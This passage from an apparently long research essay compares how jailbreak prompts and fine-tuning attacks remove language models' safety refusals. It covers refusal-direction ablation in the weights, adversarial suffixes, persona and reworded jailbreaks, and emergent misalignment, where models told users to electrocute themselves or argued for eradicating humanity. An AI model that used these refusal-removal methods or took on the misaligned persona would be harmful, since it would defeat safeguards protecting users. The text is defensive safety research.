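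The amount of data also differs, with 1,600 training examples against dozens of demonstrations. But in the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had typically already risen by 9 points after the first 200 examples, out of an eventual 22. The two studies also used different questions and counted compliance differently. These differences probably explain much of the gap between their starting rates for Llama (33.8 and 0.7 per cent), but it's harder to see how they could reverse the direction of the effect.

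Perhaps the most important difference is that the harmless demonstrations in the 0.54 result appeared in the same prompts as harmful ones. They may have worked by diluting the harmful examples, and harmless data might do the same in a mixed training set. A direct comparison would need to test harmless examples both alone and mixed with harmful ones. Until someone runs that comparison, the opposite results are evidence against the gradient account but don't refute it.

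These results are also hard for the simplest Bayesian account to explain. If harmless exchanges in a prompt are evidence for a cautious assistant, training on such exchanges should raise the prior probability of a cautious assistant, and refusals should become more common. To explain why refusals become less common instead, a Bayesian has to claim that fine-tuning changes more than the prior, or changes the prior in a way that doesn't follow from the evidence in the data.

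### Three ways to remove refusals from the weights

The argument for a single mechanism treats fine-tuning attacks as one kind of thing. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tested whether they are. They made three unsafe versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate compliant answers to 64 harmful requests.
- Reinforcement learning used harmful requests without answers, and another model rewarded responses that broke a safety policy.
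- The last version involved no training. Kabir and Tiganj edited the weights so that they could no longer write to the refusal direction, along which the activations for refused and accepted requests differ.

All the versions scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness on the two main benchmarks. Their other abilities differed greatly.

| Test | Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Refusal direction removed |
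|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | Qwen | 83.8% | 74.6% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| | Llama | 76.9% | 2.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Programming, correct | Qwen | 85.4% | 71.3% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| | Llama | 68.3% | 0.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Invents facts about things that don't exist | Qwen | 60.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 75.5% |
| | Llama | 16.0% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 12.5% |

Reinforcement learning preserved the models' skills in mathematics and programming, but it made them accept almost any request, including impossible ones. Fifty more steps of training to admit when a request was impossible reduced how often Llama made things up from 97.0 to 2.0 per cent, and Qwen from 98.8 to 78.8 per cent. Both models remained nearly as willing as before to answer harmful requests. Reinforcement learning also lowered Llama's score on a test of truthfulness from 55.0 to 45.0.

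Kabir and Tiganj next asked the models whether harmful requests broke safety policies and whether an assistant should refuse them. After reinforcement learning, both models judged about as well as the originals, although they would carry out the same requests. After supervised fine-tuning, their judgement collapsed. Removing the refusal direction impaired judgement somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

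If a model can still detect harm, a safety reminder in the prompt might restore some refusals. The next table gives the average harmfulness with and without an instruction to reflect on safety standards.

| Model | Attack | Direct request | With safety reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 2.5 |
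| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection restrains the models trained by reinforcement learning but has a negligible effect after supervised fine-tuning. That is a fair description of Qwen. In Llama, however, reflection had nearly the same effect in both cases, lowering the score by 2.4 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 2.3 after reinforcement learning. It lowered the score after supervised fine-tuning even though Llama's judgement of harm had collapsed. Either the model needs no explicit judgement to respond to the reminder, or its answers scored lower for another reason. For example, a model that can no longer solve simple mathematics problems may write less coherent answers when a prompt becomes more complicated.

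The attacks differ more consistently in their internal effects. On harmful requests, activations after reinforcement learning stayed closest to those of the original model and differed mainly in the later layers. Supervised fine-tuning changed activations the most, and did so throughout the network. Kabir and Tiganj also tried to repair the models by restoring the original refusal direction in their activations. The repair worked well on models from which they had removed that direction, partly after reinforcement learning, and not at all after supervised fine-tuning. The first result is almost guaranteed, since the repair restores what the edit removed. The other two are more informative because they show that a repair that works for one kind of training attack may be useless against another.

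It is uncertain how much of this is due to the type of attack. Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training with different random seeds, and the two training methods had different learning rates and numbers of steps. They had to train longer with supervised fine-tuning to approach the harmfulness that reinforcement learning reached quickly, and the extra training did more damage. A gentler run might have left Llama able to program. The attacked models were also only roughly matched in harmfulness. On a further set of harmful requests, Llama complied with 46.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 80.7 per cent after reinforcement learning and 77.6 per cent after removal of the refusal direction.

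Even with these reservations, the results are a problem for any argument that relies on gradient descent as the common mechanism. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both use it but produced quite different models. Editing out the refusal direction, which doesn't involve gradient descent, produced models just as harmful on the main benchmarks. Anyone who claims that a jailbreak works like a fine-tuning attack therefore needs to specify which attack they mean.

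### Prompt attacks that also work in training

Some evidence directly links prompting and fine-tuning failures. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that jailbreaks that are more effective as prompts also tend to be more severe when used in a fine-tuning attack. They caution that they had few data points, especially for prompts that work well without training.

Such a correlation can arise without any common mechanism, because the jailbreak is present in the prompt in both cases. Suppose three jailbreaks lower the log-odds of refusal in the bookshop's assistant by 1, 2 and 3, and fine-tuning lowers them by another 4 by changing a different part of the model. The combined reductions are 5, 6 and 7, which correlate perfectly with the reductions from the jailbreaks alone. A developer could still use the correlation to decide which fine-tuning attacks to test first,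 since trying a jailbreak as a prompt takes less compute than fine-tuning.

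## Whether prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks act on the same parts of the model

Researchers have identified several parts of a model that influence refusal, so they can check whether prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks affect the same ones. The best known is the refusal direction, which Kabir and Tiganj edited out of the weights in one of their attacks.

### Finding the refusal direction

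Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens after the instruction, which only mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. For each layer and each of these tokens, they averaged the activations over the harmful instructions ($\mu$) and over the harmless ones ($\nu$), and took the difference:

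$$r=\mu-\nu,\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

This produces one candidate for every combination of layer and token. The selected candidate controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions and otherwise changed the model little.

The test has two parts. Ablation removes the component along $\hat r$ from every activation $x$, in all layers and at all tokens. Addition adds the whole vector $r$ at a single layer:

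$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r^\top x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x'=x+r$$

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the averages are $(4,5)$ for harmful instructions and $(1,1)$ for harmless ones. Their difference is $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r=(0.6,\,0.8)$. An activation of $(5,5)$ has a component of 7 along $\hat r$. Ablation removes that component, leaving $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, whose component along $\hat r$ is zero. Adding $r$ to the harmless average gives the harmful average.

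Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction largely stopped them from refusing. Adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Because these tests change the activations, they show that refusal depends on the direction, but not what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues allow that it might be something like "harm" or "danger".

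The same ablation can be done in the weights by replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W-\hat r\hat r^\top W$, so that nothing in the model can write along $\hat r$. This single edit makes the model behave exactly like the ablated one on every input, whereas the implicit weight updates in the theorems about in-context learning change from query to query. A prompt could in principle have the same effect as this edit, though nothing guarantees that any prompt does.

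Arditi and colleagues also examined a prompt attack that uses an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimised to make a model comply. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, the suffix lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the harmful instruction, but the suffix shifted their attention to itself.

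The suffix therefore keeps these heads from getting their usual input, whereas the weight edit keeps them from writing along the refusal direction at all. Someone who measured only that direction would see it disappear in both cases and might conclude that the attacks work the same way. The analysis covers one suffix and one small model, so other suffixes may work differently.

### More than one direction

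The basic finding has held up in newer models. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing refused prompts with answered ones, and checks that adding or removing it has the expected effect.

The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, of tasks the model can't do, and of requests that leave out necessary details. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions are closer to one another than to the rest.

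Even so, steering along any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more of the harmful requests and refusing more of the harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of features that all the refusals share, with other features affecting how the model words a refusal.

This makes repairs hard to interpret. Even if pushing activations along one direction restores refusals after two different attacks, the attacks may not have suppressed that direction. The push may be strong enough to cause refusal by itself, as it was for the question about yoga.

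### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could fail to refuse because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it does but answers anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these cases by recording activations at two positions: the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, just before the response.

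Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations resembled those for other instructions of the same kind, harmful or harmless, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other instructions that got the same response, acceptance or refusal. The first position therefore gives a direction for harmfulness, and the second gives one for refusal. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

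Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish the two directions. They described a request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

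The test shows that the directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence about the model's judgement, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word that a refusal might contain. For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether a direction that produces "No" mediates refusal at all. The researchers replied that it may act shallowly, by making words of refusal more likely. If so, "No" could mean either that the model's judgement is intact or that the added direction has overridden it.

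They then applied both measurements to attacks. Jailbreak prompts generally moved the activations at the end of the prompt away from refusal, but for some jailbreaks, the activations at the end of the instruction still indicated harm. Training a model to accept harmful instructions (adversarial fine-tuning) also had little effect on the harmfulness measurement.

So at least some jailbreaks, like fine-tuning attacks, leave the internal sign of harm in place. This is the best evidence here that the two overlap, but it concerns something that neither attack changed. The similarity is doubtful for the refusal measurement, which is more important. According to Zhao and colleagues' project page, fine-tuning had minimal impact on the measurements of both harmfulness and refusal. If that is right, jailbreaks suppress the internal sign of refusal, while fine-tuning leaves it mostly intact but weakens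 its influence on the response.

Other evidence is less consistent. Kabir and Tiganj found that after supervised fine-tuning, models could no longer judge harm when asked about it. The models' activations may still distinguish harmful requests when their explicit answers do not, or the training in this study may have been more destructive. Many-shot jailbreaking seems to differ in the other direction, since Chen and colleagues saw activations at the question's last token drift towards those of harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness is represented at that same token, though the two groups used different axes.

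### Three jailbreaks with different signatures

Jailbreaks differ in which internal signals they suppress. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured both directions in three types of successful jailbreak. DAN asks the model to adopt a persona, PAIR uses another model to reword the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as code. The table compares these jailbreaks with ordinary harmful prompts, which activate both directions, in a late layer of Llama.

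| Jailbreak | Harmfulness direction in the prompt | Refusal direction in the prompt | Early in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Both signals strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active | Both signals strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both signals moderate |

Qwen shows similar patterns. PAIR is the most surprising case, because the model complies even though the refusal direction is active. An attack can therefore get past a refusal without suppressing that direction, at least as measured in this layer.

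Chua and colleagues conclude from the last column that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful. But they computed the harmfulness direction for responses by comparing harmful responses with harmless ones, so another harmful response should score highly on it whether or not the model uses this information. They also measured each jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find.

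These measurements of activations don't establish that the differences cause the jailbreaks to succeed. Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned models so that harmful prompts and responses activate both directions together, which cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks by a factor of nearly five. But the training also included examples of refusal, which would help on their own. The method is only meant to stop prompt attacks, so the result doesn't show whether it would also work against a fine-tuning attack.

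### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

If all jailbreaks disabled the same part of a model, a classifier trained to recognise success in some jailbreaks should also recognise it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes to predict from activations at the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods in the training data, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, the probes reached at least 70 per cent in all five models and more than 80 per cent in three.

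They then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of the training data at a time. Accuracy on the omitted method was often below chance and typically averaged under 70 per cent. Transfer was consistently better in Ministral-8B, which had not had safety training.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. This is plausible, but a probe could also fail on a new jailbreak method because it learned a shortcut. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical method succeeded 4 per cent of the time and the best one 40 per cent, so a probe can predict success well by recognising which method produced a prompt. This wouldn't help with a new method, even if every jailbreak disabled the same component. Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change activations, which nearly doubled the success rate of harmful requests in the strongest case. The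 probes therefore pick up something that affects compliance, but this doesn't show that any particular jailbreak uses it.

### Heads that refuse and heads that continue

Switching off individual components provides more direct evidence. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a jailbreak that contains no demonstrations and depends only on the position in the prompt of a phrase inviting the model to continue. They first looked for attention heads whose activations differ between the refused and successful versions of the prompt in a way that affects the output. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, these heads were mostly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27.

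They then set the output of these heads to zero. They called a head a safety head if the jailbreak succeeded more often without that head, and a continuation head if the jailbreak succeeded less often. They also multiplied the outputs of three heads of one type by five. The table gives the jailbreak's success rate on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Unchanged model | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
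|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Continuation heads push the model towards complying, while safety heads push it towards refusing. A jailbreak could therefore succeed by strengthening the continuation heads without weakening the safety heads. This would fit many-shot prompts, which set up a very regular pattern, but Deng and colleagues studied a different jailbreak. The labels "safety" and "continuation" describe only how a head affects the jailbreak's success. When Deng and colleagues amplified safety heads while asking the model to judge whether requests were harmful, the heads behaved differently in Llama and Qwen.

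### What this means for the second premise

The second premise, that jailbreaks work by conditioning a model on examples, doesn't fit any of the attacks above. The suffix, the persona, the reworded request, the disguised request and the misplaced phrase can each succeed without giving the model any examples.

In the gradient account, an example consists of a request and a response, because the gradient comes from the error on the response. The premise therefore still fails if any text that favours compliance counts as an example. A meaningless suffix, for instance, supplies no response, so it isn't clear what loss the model would be reducing. DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack also differ enough that one substitute for "examples" is unlikely to explain them all. The argument should therefore cover only many-shot jailbreaking and similar attacks.

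### Does the effect of fine-tuning fade when a jailbreak succeeds?

A more general possibility is that jailbreaks work by reducing the effect of safety training, whichever components they act on. TuCo, the measure of fine-tuning's contribution that Nuti and colleagues developed, is a way to test this. If $P$ and $F$ are the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning at the last token, summed over all layers, then

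$$\text{TuCo}=\frac{\|F\|}{\|P\|+\|F\|}$$

where the size of a vector is the sum of its absolute values. If $P$ has size 9 and $F$ has size 3, fine-tuning contributes 0.25 of the total.

TuCo fell under many-shot prompts, adversarial suffixes, and translation into languages with little training data. Nuti and colleagues also tested whether TuCo is lower when an attack succeeds. They compared pairs of prompts in which one got a harmful answer and the other didn't, and measured how often the prompt with the harmful answer had the lower TuCo, which would be 0.5 by chance.

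| Model | How often the successful prompt had the lower TuCo |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 |

Hardly any attacks on Llama 3 succeeded, so its figure is weak evidence. The other models' figures suggest that TuCo usually does fall when a jailbreak succeeds. However, the prompts that failed to get a harmful answer included harmless requests and harmful requests without a suffix. In Llama 2 7B, nearly all the successes came from prompts with a suffix, and a suffix lowers TuCo anyway, so part of the difference may come from the presence of an attack rather than its success. This is less of a problem for Gemma, which complied with about 7 per cent of requests whether or not they had a suffix.

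TuCo is also a poor tool for comparing a jailbreak with a fine-tuning attack. It measures how much the model differs from its pretrained version, and a fine-tuning attack is another source of difference. Such an attack might cancel the effect of safety training while leaving TuCo unchanged or even raising it. A jailbreak and a fine-tuning attack could therefore both reduce refusals while moving TuCo in opposite directions.

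### Removing the weights that write harmful answers

Refusal is only half of what a successful attack needs, since the model must also produce the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that do this. They first removed a model's refusals and had it answer 412 harmful requests. For each weight $w$, they then calculated the score

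$$I(w)=w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers. Setting $w$ to zero changes it by $-w$, and to a first approximation this changes the loss by $-I(w)$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answers less likely. Weights with large negative scores are therefore the ones that help to write these answers.

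Many of the high-scoring weights probably also help the model write everything else. Orgad and colleagues therefore calculated a similar score on 412 ordinary instructions, ignoring its sign, and protected the weights that mattered most for those instructions. They set the remaining high-scoring weights to zero. These made up about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

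They did this for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, then attacked the pruned models in eight ways. Harmfulness dropped sharply under nearly every attack. A pruned model given the opening of a harmful answer typically went back to refusing. If the researchers had also removed its ability to refuse, it often wrote incoherent text. Most other abilities survived, but the pruned models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, such as those about financial advice. Some of the removed weights must therefore normally suppress refusal. Removing random weights of similar size, or the weights next in the ranking, did not have the same effect.

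Different kinds of harm also largely depend on the same weights. When Orgad and colleagues chose weights using only requests for malware, pruning them also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. They had first removed requests that involved more than one kind of harm, such as requests for malware that steals personal information, which could have linked malware to privacy violations. The sets of weights chosen for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but almost not at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

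In another test, they separately pruned the weights for four abilities: writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm. Removing the weights for writing harmful answers left the other three abilities largely intact, and removing the weights for refusal left the model able to write harmful answers. The ability to write harmful answers is spread across many layers, while a few neighbouring layers are enough to locate refusal.

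### Pruning and the stages of training

The separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities seems to come from safety training. Orgad and colleagues pruned more and more weights from pretrained and safety-trained versions of the same models, and compared how much harmfulness and ordinary ability each version lost. The safety-trained versions lost more harmfulness for the same loss of ability.

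In OLMo 3 7B checkpoints taken after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduced harmful answers mainly by causing refusals, and the benefit disappeared once the researchers removed the model's ability to refuse. From preference optimisation onwards, pruning also damaged the model's ability to produce harmful answers. In the larger OLMo model that Dai and Patel tested, harmless demonstrations also stopped weakening refusal after preference optimisation. The two changes may be unrelated, but both suggest that much of the final safety behaviour develops only after supervised fine-tuning.

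This means that safety training has a deeper effect than the "wrapper" account implies, but not that it removes knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned pruned models on 30 harmful examples, harmful answers largely returned, though some had the form of a harmful answer but no usable detail. The knowledge must have survived the pruning, since 30 examples could not have retaught it.

### A shared last step

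These results don't establish a single mechanism behind all attacks, even though one intervention weakens so many of them. Every successful attack has to end with the model writing a harmful answer, however it got past the refusal. For example, removing the weights that let the bookshop's assistant write a murderer's name would stop all three attacks from revealing it: the murderer's letter to his lawyer, the two hundred invented exchanges and the retraining on catalogue entries. This would show that the attacks need the same last step, which we already knew, but not how each of them defeats the refusal.

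The same pruned models allow a rough comparison between a prompt attack and a training attack. The table gives average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after pruning.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning on Dolly | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| 256 harmful demonstrations | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

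In Llama, pruning removes 88 per cent of the harmfulness that follows fine-tuning but only 44 per cent under many-shot jailbreaking. In the larger Qwen model, it removes 32 per cent after fine-tuning and 95 per cent under many-shot jailbreaking. The attack that pruning stops better therefore differs between the two models. If both attacks depended equally on the removed weights, one would expect similar reductions within each model.

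With up to four demonstrations, the pruned Llama model was almost harmless. With 16, it scored 0.245, slightly more than the original model's 0.218, and its score then levelled off while the original's kept rising. A prompt full of harmful answers may supply some of what the pruned model can no longer produce without it. Yet both pruned Qwen models scored below 0.05 with up to 256 demonstrations.

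These comparisons have obvious limits. The fine-tuning data was harmless and the demonstrations were harmful. The researchers also used different sets of requests for the two attacks, and for the many-shot attack they kept the worst of three answers. Fine-tuning might also rebuild what pruning removed, which a prompt can't do because it leaves the weights alone. (Pruning can reduce emergent misalignment too, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples, but the weights involved are different.)

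### The experiment that is missing

A proper test would put a set of harmful requests and compliant answers in the prompt of one copy of a model and fine-tune another copy on the same set. Researchers would adjust the number of examples or training steps until both copies refused new harmful requests equally often. They would then apply the same repair to both, such as resetting the activations along the refusal direction, or the outputs of the safety heads, to their values in the original model with no demonstrations in the prompt.

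The result could be the share of lost refusals that the repair restores:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{repaired}}-p_{\text{attacked}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{attacked}}}$$

Here each $p$ is a refusal rate. In the bookshop example, resetting the part that recognises spoilers gave an $R$ of 1 for the retrained assistant and 0 for the prompted one. If the attacks overlap causally, $R$ should be similar for both copies whichever repair the researchers try.

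The repair should also leave the model's responses to harmless requests unchanged. Otherwise, it may only be making the model refuse requests in general. A random direction of the same size would be a useful control.

Kabir and Tiganj have done half of this experiment. They restored the original refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning, and refusals did not return. The remaining half is to try the same repair on a copy of the model with the same examples in its prompt. If refusals returned there, the prompt and the training would have stopped the model from refusing in different ways. If refusals did not return there either, this repair could not settle the question, and researchers would have to find one that works on at least one of the two copies.

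A second version of the experiment would use harmless examples, which seem to have opposite effects on Llama's refusals when used for training and when placed in a prompt. If that contrast is real, recording the refusal direction and the safety heads in each copy of the model would be a good way to look for where the two effects diverge.

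## Broad misalignment from narrow examples, in training and in prompts

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow bad examples. It can arise from examples in a prompt or in training, so research on it comes closest to comparing the same examples in both settings.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers usually measure the effect by asking a few open-ended questions, having another language model score the answers for alignment and coherence, and counting the answers that are coherent but badly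 misaligned.

Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak because the questions are harmless. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect. A model can therefore become broadly misaligned without losing many of its refusals, and findings about refusal may not apply to emergent misalignment.

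Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as testing a security scanner. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned, so the bad code alone can't explain the effect.

### Eight bad answers in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues reported that harmful examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, with no change to the weights. But prompts in this line of work present the examples as earlier exchanges and end where the assistant should reply, so they both expose the model to harmful text and cue it to continue in the same way.

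Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. One prompt contained eight demonstrations in which the assistant gave reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. A second prompt presented the same eight answers word for word as excerpts from documents, without the users' questions. They then put 64 other questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and repeated the experiment with ten different sets of advice.

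With financial advice, 30.6 per cent of answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6 per cent after documents. With sports advice, the figures were 32.3 and 0.8 per cent. The gap was nearly as large when Liu and colleagues left out every question that touched on money, physical danger, health or crime, so the model wasn't just giving more bad advice on the same subject. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each answer found a similar gap.

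The gap was different in other models, at about 11 points for Grok 4.1 with financial advice and close to zero for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a smaller test.

To find out which feature of the demonstrations mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice to Gemini in several ways.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned answers |
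|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The log, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Misaligned answers depend on the prompt presenting the bad advice as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer layout has almost no effect by itself, and the instruction to continue produced no misaligned answers when paired with harmless documents of the same length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would give the same pattern, since a model that imitates bad advice will give bad advice.

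In a related test, Gemini was given a description of a misaligned persona but no examples, and 68.8 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The Bayesian account explains both this result and jailbreaks without demonstrations more easily than the gradient account does.

The source of the text can matter as well. Liu and colleagues placed the financial advice either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and told the model to continue the pattern. Gemini gave misaligned answers 52.4 per cent of the time when the advice came from the assistant and 44.8 per cent when it came from the tool. Grok's rates were 35.2 and 1.0 per cent.

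### Framing the same code in two ways

The control with a legitimate purpose suggests that framing matters in training too. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this effect by comparing gradients. The two datasets of insecure code contain identical responses, so a model that learned only to reproduce the code should receive similar training signals from both. Giordani computed the gradient for one weight matrix in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 400 examples from each dataset. The gradients were often similar within a dataset, but between datasets they were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. The errors on individual tokens showed the same pattern.

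But "opposite" is misleading here, because Giordani subtracted the average from the gradients before comparing them. Suppose one framing gives the gradient $(10,1)$ and the other $(10,-1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so a training step on either would move the weights in almost the same direction. Subtracting the average, $(10,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, whose cosine similarity is −1. The result therefore shows that framing changes the gradient, but not that the two datasets push the weights in opposite directions overall. Giordani also cautions that other differences between the datasets could be responsible for the result.

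The behaviour of the trained models is better evidence that framing matters. The format of the data matters too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average.

Framing seems to have a similar but not identical effect in prompts and in training. In a prompt, it affects whether the model treats the harmful answers as a pattern to follow. Fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing the answer whatever the request says, so framing can only affect what else the model learns along with it. For example, if a user wanted flawed code for a good reason, writing it doesn't suggest that the assistant is malicious.

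In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the closest match to the legitimate-purpose control is the prompt that labels its exchanges as negative examples. Both remove the broad misalignment. But the label is still in the prompt when the model answers the next question, while the trained model answers without the explanation that accompanied its training data. A better test would put both versions of the insecure code in a prompt as demonstrations. Neither Giordani nor Liu and colleagues did this.

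### Similar data, different results

Two groups tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice from the same collection of datasets, which allows a rough comparison of fine-tuning and prompting. The model became broadly misaligned when Rao and colleagues fine-tuned it on this advice, but gave no misaligned answers when Liu and colleagues put eight examples in its prompt.

Eight examples may be too few, since Rao and colleagues used 6,000. But the much larger Qwen2.5-72B gave no misaligned answers even with 128 examples of financial advice in its prompt. Liu and colleagues report that most of the open models they tested refused or became incoherent.

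More examples didn't increase misalignment in Gemini either. With two, four or eight financial examples, around 40 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned, but with 64, only 7.8 per cent were. Many-shot jailbreaking becomes stronger with more examples, and one would expect the same here if each example worked like another training step. Liu and colleagues ran this test with only one set of examples, so something other than the number of examples, such as which ones they added, could have caused the decline.

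Li and colleagues directly compared the two methods in four models. They measured how far each test question was from the insecure-code training data in the original model's activations, and how malicious the answer was. A negative correlation means questions further from the training data got less malicious answers.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Malicious system prompt | Eight malicious demonstrations |
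|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a persona that a prompt induces. In the table, fine-tuning and prompting did produce misaligned answers to different questions. But the demonstrations were malicious answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used as a test, not insecure code, so there was little reason for their effect to fade with distance from the code. It might still fade with distance from the demonstrations themselves. The system prompt also matched fine-tuning almost exactly in Olmo, which doesn't fit the claim of a fundamental difference.

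### Directions, attention heads and characters

Li and colleagues summarise two 2025 papers that connect emergent misalignment to personas inside the model. Runjin Chen and colleagues obtained "persona vectors" by comparing activations under malicious and kind system prompts, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along these vectors. Miles Wang and colleagues found features of a "misaligned persona" that can steer the behaviour of fine-tuned models.

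Persona vectors link prompting and training, because prompts define the direction and training moves the model along it. However, those prompts were instructions, so we can't tell from this link whether a series of bad demonstrations has the same effect inside the model.

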